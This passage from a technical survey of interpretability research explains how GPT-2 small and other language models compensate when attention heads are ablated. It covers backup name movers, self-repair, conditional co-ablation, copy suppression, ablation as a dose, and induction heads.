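Ablating one head at a time ranks C first, although A and B together account for two thirds of the logit difference. A top-k curve that follows this ranking (C, then A, then B) shows losses of 17%, 30% and 83%, with the jump at the end because A and B are redundant and B is removed last. In the order A, B, C, the losses are 13%, 67% and 83%, and the behaviour looks much more concentrated.

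A and B act almost like an OR gate, where either head is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that experiments that break a behaviour cannot fully recover such gates. The reverse experiment, which patches outputs from a successful run into a failing one, works poorly on a head like B. B writes only 0.2 on a successful run, so patching its output restores only 0.2. B becomes important only when A is gone, so the researcher has to remove A to see this.

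### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Most classes in their circuit contained several similar heads, so they ablated all the name movers at once. To their surprise, the model still did the task. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model to see which heads now wrote the name.

Of the eight selected backup heads, only 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and writes towards that name. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". So "backup" describes a head's effect after the ablation, not one shared mechanism.

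Wang's group guessed that dropout caused the backup heads to form. Dropout randomly zeroes some of a network's activations during training, so the network does better if other components can make up for the missing ones. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

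In one example from *The Hydra Effect*, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased the direct effect of attention layer 20 and hardly changed that of the other attention layers. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the leading token's score also lowered it less. When layers around the middle of the network were ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

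McGrath's group use a toy model to distinguish these responses. One component writes $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. With erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is zero whether or not one ablates the first component. With self-repair, $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, so the output stays at $u$. Ablation doesn't change the output in either case, but the model still produces the signal only with self-repair.

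They originally wanted to automate ablation studies. They warn that choosing the next component to ablate by its total effect relies on a measurement that partly reflects how the network behaves after it is damaged. Because the network usually compensates only partly for the damage, they expect such a procedure to still give some useful information.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

The early evidence came from narrow tasks, where redundancy may be easier to find. Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant components, though two components can look redundant on a small part of what the model does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on a million tokens of general training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's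 direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, across several model families and sizes. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation. On some tokens, the model's prediction improved when they removed a head that had been helping.

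Part of the repair comes from the normalisation step just before the unembedding. This step divides the final vector by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the vector counts for more. If the head can affect the output only directly, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

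where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has responded. By a rough estimate, this effect restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat it as showing that the effect exists more than how large it is.

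Another part of the repair comes from neurons in the last MLP layer that normally cancel some of a head's output. Suppose a head's direct effect is to add 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can do much of the repair on any one token. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 11,008 neurons in that layer, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons do this varies with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

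In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) extend the idea by arguing that apparent self-repair occurs when ablation releases an opposition already present in the intact model. Such opposition may be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

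The backup name movers probably have a role in the intact model too, since Rushing and Nanda report that they move names there on general text. When the researchers fed the backups the vector that the name movers read, the backups started moving names. They suggest that an early component marks that a name is needed, and that the first head able to supply it does so and removes the mark. With the name movers gone, the mark would stay and a later head would act on it. They call this account speculative, and note that the model doesn't seem to compensate at all for the loss of some heads, such as previous token heads and induction heads.

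Ranking heads by the effect of removing them is still fairly reliable when other heads partly compensate for the loss, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they usually stay near the top. The name movers are an exception, because compensation hides nearly nine tenths of their effect.

### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher could find head B in the invented example by ablating A and then looking for heads that have started to matter. Gong and colleagues turn this into a score that they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a main set of heads $\mathcal{S}$, here the three name movers, and the method scores each remaining head $u$ as follows:

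1. Run the intact model and save its logits, $z_0$.
2. Ablate $u$ alone. The change in the logits is $\delta_u = z_0 - z_{u}$.
3. Ablate the whole main set and save the logits, $z_{\mathcal{S}}$.
4. Ablate the main set and $u$ together. The further change is $\delta_{u|\mathcal{S}} = z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S}\cup u}$.

The score is the growth in the size of the head's effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(\delta_{u|\mathcal{S}}) - E(\delta_u)$$

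To measure the size of a change $v$, they take its variance over the vocabulary, weighting each token by the probability $p_i$ that the intact model gives it, and average over the prompts:

$$E(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, as it should. The measure also doesn't need a list of correct answers. If we use the logit difference instead of $E$ in the invented example, B scores 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 and C scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because C matters equally with and without A.

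Gong's group prove two propositions about the score. The first is that measurements of single heads in the intact model can be too little to find a backup. Their proof builds a model whose logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

Here $w$ is a push towards some answer, $q$ is 1 while the main set is present and 0 once it is gone, and $a_b$ is the activation of the backup, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the backup is ablated. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of a useless head that appears nowhere in the formula. Once $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating the backup removes the push, while ablating the useless head still does nothing.

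This is an extreme case, because the eight real backups already add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. The proposition also covers only scores computed for one head at a time, and this restriction matters.

The second proposition says what the growth consists of. For two heads, define the interaction $I$ as the effect of ablating both minus the two separate effects. For A and B that is 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.4, which is also B's score. For a larger group, the interaction is whatever remains after one subtracts the interactions of all smaller groups inside it. Then

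$$\delta_{u|\mathcal{S}} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq \mathcal{S}} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

The sum runs over every non-empty subset $R$ of the main set. With three name movers it has seven terms. The method finds their total without computing any of them, so it can't separate them, and terms with opposite signs may cancel. The identity holds for any model, so whether a high score marks a backup has to be tested experimentally.

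The compute required grows in proportion to the number of heads. After the intact run, the method needs two runs for each candidate and one for the main set, or 283 runs for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. Measuring every pair of a candidate and a name mover would take 567 runs and would still miss interactions among larger groups of heads. Scoring all 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took six minutes on one GPU.

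### Does the score find the backups?

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads and compared the ranking with the eight backups on Wang's list. Conditional co-ablation reached a ROC-AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC | Backups among the top eight |
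|---|---|---|
| Ablation of each head in the intact model | 0.603 | 0 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 | 0 |
| Ablation effect after the main set is gone, without the subtraction | 0.758 | 1 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 4 |
| Same two effects, as a ratio | 0.984 | 5.75 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 | 3 |

ROC-AUC makes a ranking look better than it is when so few heads are positives. Only half of the backups ranked in the top eight, and a researcher would have to examine 20 heads to find about six backups. The ratio did better than the difference, but Gong's group kept the difference because the second proposition applies to it and ratios become unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

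The method in the last row weakens the case for ablating the main set first. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers, without modifying the model. Because it compares heads with one another, it falls outside the first proposition. Like conditional co-ablation, it still needs the main set.

The reference list may favour the method, because Wang's group compiled it by watching what changed after a knockout. Gong and colleagues built a second list from the intact model alone, using where each head attends, whether it copies names and how little it contributes. Three of its five heads are on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 against the second list, and single-head ablation scored 0.444.

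The result depends on which heads are removed first. Gong's group sampled 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in the size of the change to the output. When these trios served as the main set, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than chance. Normalisation doesn't explain the result, because the score rose to 0.983 when they held the normalisation scale at its value in the intact model.

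They also tested whether the eight top-ranked heads compensate for the missing name movers by fixing these heads' outputs to their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they fixed the documented backups and 0.27 when they fixed random heads. Measured by direct attribution, the combined contribution of the eight documented backups rose from +0.57 to +1.68 when the name movers were removed. The combined contribution of the 133 other heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, so the documented backups supply only about half of the compensation that comes from heads.

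### Completing the circuit, and other models

Gong's group next tested whether the new heads fix the incomplete circuit. They measured how much the logit difference drops after removing the name movers from the whole model and after removing them from the circuit alone. The gap between the two drops is their measure of incompleteness. For a circuit without backups, the gap was 0.47. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. For the circuit with the documented backups, it was 0.30.

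This is much easier than Wang's greedy search, because it removes only one set of heads. Low incompleteness also doesn't prove that the heads are the right ones. Ranking heads by their effect after removal, without the subtraction, gave the lowest incompleteness of all, 0.18, but only one of the eight heads was a documented backup.

Gong and colleagues therefore also compared the effect of removing the name movers plus the eight selected heads with that of removing the name movers plus the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, against 1.24 for random heads, a modest improvement given that the intact value is 2.57. The predicted probabilities matched better.

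No list of documented backup heads exists for other models, so the researchers ran a different test on eight of them, from 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They took the four strongest induction heads in each model as the main set, added ten heads from the ranking, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated random sequence when these heads were removed. Removing the main set and these ten heads did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the main set and ten random heads.

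Simpler rankings also beat random heads, though. Single-head ablation picked more damaging heads than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models, and the gradient-based estimate did slightly better on average. Conditional co-ablation has so far shown a clear advantage only on the name task in GPT-2 small. In a further test there, covering four kinds of main set, its score agreed with the repair each head carried in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

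Removing the main components may not reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, deleted the circuit it had found in each of four models and searched again with the same method. The second search found no compact circuit that could do the task. The study reports this only for its own search method, which estimates effects from gradients and could miss a dormant backup.

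The main limit of conditional co-ablation is that the analyst must supply the main set. The set need not be complete, since giving the method just one of the three name movers still yielded a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Including wrong heads does more harm. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the correct three lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. In GPT-2 small, direct logit attribution would identify a good main set, because the name movers contribute so much of the answer directly. In a model that nobody has mapped, the method would still produce a ranking from a wrong main set, and the analyst would have no list of known backups to check it against.

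## A head that suppresses copying, and what ablation releases

Backup heads account for only part of the model's recovery when the name movers are ablated. Another part comes from the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. These heads lower the correct name's score in the intact model, but they lower it much less once the name movers stop writing that name. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the copy score with the sign of each head's OV matrix reversed, the two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

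It is odd that training leaves a model with heads that push against the right answer. Wang's group guessed that they help the model "hedge", since training heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, but did not test this. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text, where the word the model is about to copy is often wrong.

### How head 10.7 works

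Take the phrase "All's fair in love and". McDougall's group describe three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

They call this copy suppression. It also happens in the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, and head 10.7 lowers its score. The only difference is that here the copied word is the right answer.

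McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For the OV circuit, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to only one token, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their". On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token's logit was among the ten most lowered in 78.24% of cases.

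For the QK circuit, McDougall's group used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent the model being about to predict that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the key that best matched this query was the key of the same token. Because GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to embed and to unembed tokens, the head might instead be attending to earlier copies of the current word. But the match was much weaker when the group built the queries from the tokens' embeddings, so the head does seem to respond to the predicted word.

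They also looked at the 5% of text positions where removing the head hurt the model most, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these positions, all three steps were visible: a word from the text was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention weight, and the word was among the ten that the head lowered most.

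### How much of the head this explains

To put a number on the whole mechanism, McDougall's group built an ablation that deletes everything else the head does. At each position it keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly there, and replaces the rest with averages. From what remains, it keeps only the part that lowers each attended token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions), and compared the result with fully mean-ablating the head's direct effect:

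$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

Restricting both where the head attends and what it writes preserved 76.9% of its effect. Restricting only where it attends preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of what the description misses is in the head's output.

The 76.9% figure depends on the metric. In the published version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also measured how far the loss moved on each token, in either direction, and by that measure the share was 45%. Many other heads in the last three layers also kept more than half of their effect when the researchers restricted those heads' attention and output in the same way. A fair baseline for 76.9% is therefore above 50%, not zero, although head 10.7 did score highest.

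The head is also less specific than the "love" example suggests. In 42% of the cases where it attended strongly to a word in real text, that word was among the ten most suppressed, but another word was suppressed more. Nine times out of ten the other word was closely related, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

The mechanism also acts on tokens other than names. On repeated sequences of random tokens, some heads lower the score of the token that would continue the repetition. McDougall's group measured this in several model families and found that heads with a strong effect also tended to suppress the right name in the name task. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked highest on both measures. The group found suppressing heads in models with up to 6 billion parameters and weaker ones in the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, which may mean that larger models spread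 the suppression over more heads.

### Why a model gains from it

Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared, so a model can do fairly well by raising the score of words it has already seen. This copying produces mistakes like "All's fair in love and love", and a later head that lowers the copied word's score reduces the loss. Head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's loss on average, but McDougall's group found almost as many positions where it did harm as where it helped.

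Another possible explanation is that the head formed to reduce overconfidence. Raising a probability that is already close to one lowers a model's loss only slightly, but it raises the loss a lot if the prediction is wrong. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence more than any other head, and removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues note that this could be a side effect and not the reason the head formed. They also considered whether the head corrects for the shared embedding matrix, which tends to make a model repeat the current word, but this can't be the full explanation because suppressing heads also form in models with separate matrices.

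They proposed using training checkpoints to see whether suppressing heads form along with the copying they correct. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did something similar with Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. Early in training, these models do worse than chance on the name task. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name the higher logit in only 31.7% of sentences, and the average logit difference was −0.75.

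Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to 21 heads. When they replaced these heads' outputs with their average outputs on sentences in which no name repeats, the logit difference rose by 0.80. When they changed the name that the heads received from the first mention of the repeated name, the heads wrote the substitute, so they were copying. The head that later lowers the repeated name was almost inactive at this stage. It put less than 1% of its attention on the repeated mention, compared with 85% 1,000 steps later. Moving this head's final weights into the early model raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In two larger models, the same transplant moved the logit difference 68% and 41% of the way.

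Copying appeared before suppression in these models, as we would expect if suppression corrects crude copying. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to know why. Suppression may only become useful once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may set the order. Unlike head 10.7, their suppressing heads lower the wrong name's score, which helps on the name task.

### What suppression does to a ranking

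Like the cancelling neurons that Rushing and Nanda found, a suppressing head makes a mover look less important under ablation than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a later head cancels half of that. Ablating the mover then lowers the logit difference by only 1.0, so an unsuppressed head that adds 1.2 would rank above it.

Researchers can correct for this by holding the suppressing head at its original output while ablating the mover. In the example, they then measure the full loss of 2.0.

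Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured the real heads in GPT-2 small with mean ablation, using 128 pairs of names and eight sentence forms:

| Heads removed | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | −0.30 |
| Two negative name movers | +2.27 |
| All five, if the effects simply added | +1.97 |
| All five, as measured | +0.14 |

Removing the negative heads helps the right name a great deal when the name movers are in place, but makes little difference when the name movers are removed, because the negative heads then have much less to suppress. The gap between the last two rows is 1.83, compared with a corresponding gap of 1.08 for the name movers and the backups. It was also the larger gap under zero ablation (1.68 against 1.27).

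Ablating the two heads that work against copying has an effect over seven times as large as ablating the three that copy. Ranking heads by how much their ablation hurts performance would put the negative heads last. Ranking them by absolute effect would put the negative heads first, so a top-k ablation curve would start with the model improving at the task.

Erramilli also tried to predict the effect of removing arbitrary sets of these heads. A term for the interaction between name movers and negative heads cut the average error by a third, from 0.39 to 0.26, while a term for name movers and backups cut it only to 0.38. In a later test on other sentences, *ObserverBench* found a smaller reduction, from 0.47 to 0.39, and no further reduction from adding the other pairs. It warns that this doesn't show that one pair uniquely explains the effects.

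Other measurements give a different breakdown. McDougall's group measured how much each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference changed when they ablated the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total change, and most of the rest came from other components, including the backups.

When the name movers write a name, the suppressing heads attend to that name more and lower its score, while the backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both responses, and both reversals raise the correct name's score. Ablating suppressing head 10.7 also makes 11.10 suppress more, because 10.7 no longer lowers a word's score before 11.10 responds to it.

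### Ablation as a dose

If a suppressing head responds to how strongly earlier heads write a name, the result of an ablation should depend on how much of that writing the ablation removes. Ahmad and colleagues built a scale for this. They take pairs of prompts with opposite right answers and choose an upstream component, the core, that carries the difference. Let $a$ be the core's activation on the prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, replacing the activation with any value $v$ amounts to a dose

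$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The intact model has λ = +1. At λ = 0 the core no longer favours either answer, and at λ = −1 it has the partner prompt's value.

They then measure a downstream component's contribution $E$ at each dose. This is the amount by which the model's margin for the right answer falls when they replace that component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, whose core they dose by the same rule. A positive $E$ means that the component supports the right answer. They propose that

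$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes without information from the core. The model's weights fix the slope γ, so it is present before any ablation. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, since its contribution rises as the core's signal shrinks, and one with positive γ is a relay.

Suppose the prompt is the Mary sentence and its partner swaps the two names. In this example, with invented numbers, a name mover's activation is 5 on the prompt and 1 on the partner, so $m$ = 3 and $\Delta$ = −4. The mover's average activation over a set of reference sentences is 3.4. A later suppressing head has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.8.

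| What replaces the mover's activation | Value | Dose λ | Later head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 5 | +1 | −0.60 |
| Average over reference sentences | 3.4 | +0.2 | +0.04 |
| Value from the partner sentence | 1 | −1 | +1.00 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | +1.40 |

The later head's contribution rises by 0.64 under mean ablation and by 2.0 under zero ablation. With either method, a researcher might report that the head had compensated for the ablation, by very different amounts, although its contribution is the same linear function of the dose in both cases. That contribution becomes positive once the dose falls below +0.25 and keeps growing at negative doses, where the mover favours "John" and suppressing "John" helps "Mary".

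For the two name movers in layer 9, Ahmad's group found that mean ablation gave an average dose close to zero, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of sentence pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. Resample ablation is more erratic, because a donor sentence with the same answer gives a dose near +1 (no change) and one with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1. Some of the token-to-token variation in earlier studies of self-repair may therefore come from uncontrolled doses.

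### The evidence for the law

Most of the evidence comes from a task that involves no copying from the input. Ahmad's group asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether a factual statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict, and the group used these as the core. For the downstream candidates, the group chose mostly neurons and some pieces of attention heads whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

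Of 81 candidates that the core could influence, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested it at +½ and −½. The line predicted the new values to within about 9% of the component's range, and the fits explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted them better, so the test shows only that the response is smooth and roughly linear. Beyond −1 the response levels off and the line overshoots, so the +1.40 in the invented table is probably too high.

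For the name task, the core was heads 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small. Ahmad's group tested ten heads in the next two layers, and seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. The seven include 10.0, which is also a name mover, and 11.6, which Ahmad's group label a backup although it isn't in Wang's circuit.

The three exceptions were heads 10.1 and 10.6, which hardly responded, and 11.10, whose response was curved. Head 11.10 receives much of the core's signal through 10.7. When Ahmad's group controlled 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled.

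The weights also gave some indication of which heads would respond. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope correlated at 0.82 with how well the name movers' output aligned with the later head's query weights, but it did not correlate with alignment to the key or value weights. This agrees with McDougall's finding that what earlier heads write affects where head 10.7 attends.

The name-task result is suggestive at best because it covers only ten heads in one small model. The fit also relies heavily on the intact model's data point. Without that point, two of the ten heads no longer pass, and head 8.10 starts to pass even though it comes before the core and can't depend on it. With a different comparison setup, all ten heads pass.

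### Recruitment or release

Self-repair can be interpreted in two ways. On the recruitment interpretation, idle heads start to copy when the main heads are ablated. On the release interpretation, which Ahmad's group favour, other components were already counteracting the main heads, and ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

Under release, a head should lower the right name's score in the intact model. Weakening the name movers should shrink this negative contribution from the first small step until it stops near zero, because removing the suppression can't raise the score by more than the suppression lowered it. Under recruitment, the head's contribution should be close to zero in the intact model and rise above zero, perhaps only after the name movers have lost most of their output.

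Release explains head 10.7 well, since the head's weights, its behaviour on ordinary text and its steep slope are all consistent with this explanation. The backup heads are harder to account for. In the study that introduced conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6 added 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after they removed the name movers, while a randomly chosen head stayed near 0.01. Release of opposition can't explain this increase, because head 10.6 wasn't opposing the right name in the intact model. It was already active there, though, with 29% of its attention on the right name.

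A head can also have a negative slope without suppressing anything. For example, a backup head might copy the right name a little in the intact model and steadily more as the name movers weaken. The straight lines are evidence against heads that switch on suddenly, but they are compatible with heads that gradually copy more.

Head 10.6 is also one of the two that barely responded on the dose scale. The results may differ because the interventions did. Ahmad's group exchanged one name for the other, so the name movers were still writing names at every dose. Gong's group removed the name movers' output entirely. A head that responds to the absence of any name, as Rushing and Nanda speculated backups might, would respond only in the second experiment. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no effect in the intact model and becomes active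 only under ablation.

An experiment could separate the two readings by scaling the name movers' output down to zero in small steps, without swapping any names, and recording each later head's contribution to the right name's logit. The contributions of suppressing heads should rise from below zero towards zero, and those of recruited heads should rise from about zero to well above it. Both responses probably occur together, since *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits the repair in the larger GPT-2 XL into these two parts and attributes about half of it to the backup response when ten heads are removed.

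## Induction heads and the copying of repeated text

The name task tests whether a model can copy one word in a sentence with a fixed form. Language models also copy longer stretches, such as a title and surname that recur in a story or a whole paragraph that appears twice. Much of this copying depends on induction heads, which are easier to test than name movers because researchers can make any amount of repeated text out of random tokens.

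### How induction works

Suppose a story contains the phrase "Professor Okafor", and "Professor" comes up again a page later. An induction head makes "Okafor" more probable as the next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, so the mechanism has two steps (treating each word as one token):

1. At "Okafor", a previous-token head attends to the word just before and adds information about "Professor" to the residual stream.
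2. At the later "Professor", the induction head attends to the position whose key carries information about a preceding "Professor". That position is "Okafor", and the head's OV circuit raises the logit of "Okafor".

The previous-token head acts by changing the induction head's keys. Let $W_{QK}$ be the matrix with which the induction head scores pairs of positions, and let $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The part of the attention score between the current position *i* and an earlier position *j* that comes through this route is roughly

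$$x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

In a working induction head, this score is large when the token at *i* is the same as the token at *j* − 1. Because the previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer, a one-layer model can't have induction heads of this kind.

This is the simplest version of the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that it becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs, though the principle stays the same. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so its heads could find the position of the earlier "Professor" and attend to the next one.

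Induction heads and name movers both copy what they attend to, but different information directs their attention. At the last word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an induction head should attend to "the", because "the" followed the earlier "to", and so it should favour "the" as the next word. A name mover attends to "Mary", because the S-inhibition heads have changed its query to steer it away from the repeated name. Induction works for any token but depends on word order, while the name movers' choice depends on which name occurs twice.

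### Scoring heads on random tokens

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, both measured on random tokens. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second is copying, in which the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens keeps word patterns learned in training from affecting the test.

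For prefix matching, Olsson's group repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the attention that each token gave to the right earlier positions. Later studies use similar scores. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats a sequence of $N$ = 1,000 common tokens once and computes

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. With the four tokens A B C D and then A B C D again, the second A is at position 5 and the score counts its attention to position 2, which holds the first B. A head that always puts all its weight on the right position scores 1.

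The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues converted a head's output on 25 random tokens to logits and computed the share of the total logit increase across those tokens that went to the attended token. Heads that scored high on prefix matching were also more likely to copy, but a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

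The list of induction heads also depends on the test. The circuit for the name task includes heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 of GPT-2 small, which the researchers chose for their effect on that task. The five heads with the highest induction scores on repeated random tokens are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. Only 5.5 and 6.9 are on both lists.

### Induction gain

The second list comes from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a study by a different Wang from the one who led the work on name movers. It measures copying by feeding the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of the block. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The induction gain is

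$$G = (\text{average loss on the random block}) - (\text{average loss on the repeat})$$

GPT-2 small has an average loss of 12.61 on the random block and 0.21 on the repeat, a gain of 12.40. Guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. The model does worse than that on the random block because it favours tokens that would make ordinary text. On the repeat, it gives the right token a probability of about 81% (a geometric mean, like the other probabilities below).

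The gain isolates copying because the two blocks contain the same tokens in the same order. The model can't predict these tokens from its training, and the repeat differs only in that each token appeared 128 positions earlier. An ablation that damages the model in general should raise both losses by similar amounts and leave the gain mostly unchanged. The gain can also shrink because the loss on the first block falls, so it helps to look at the two losses separately.

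For each ablation, Wang reports the share of the gain that it destroys. The gain is measured on a logarithmic scale, which affects how concentrated the copying looks. Ablating the top five induction heads of GPT-2 small destroys 60.8% of the gain and raises the loss on the repeat to 7.65. The right token's probability falls from 81% to about 0.05%, so by probability hardly any copying is left. But the right token is still about 130 times as probable as on the random block, which accounts for the remaining 39% of the gain.

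### Finding a group of 30 heads from the weights

Five heads are 3.5% of the 144 in GPT-2 small. To look for others that contribute, Wang grouped the heads by how well each one's output lines up with what later heads read. The first step is a coupling coefficient for every pair of an earlier head (the writer) and a later head (the reader):

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

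Here $W$ is the writer's OV matrix, $R$ is the matrix through which the reader reads its keys, queries or values, and the bars denote a matrix's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). $C$ is zero if the reader reads from none of the directions the writer writes to, and it is at most 1. For randomly oriented matrices, $C^2$ averages one divided by the number of dimensions in the residual stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small. Elhage's group had introduced this score to test individual pairs of heads.

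GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections, counting three channels for each pair of heads. Nearly half are well above the random level, so Wang compared each connection with others in the same channel that span the same number of layers, and kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five groups of 19 to 38, with more links inside the groups than between them.

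One group of 30 heads, 21% of the model's heads, contains all five induction heads, and these five stayed together in ten runs of the algorithm with different random seeds. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 were always grouped with them, but 10.0 never was. The previous-token head 4.11, which also belongs to the name circuit, was the strongest writer into the keys of every induction head, as the two-step mechanism predicts.

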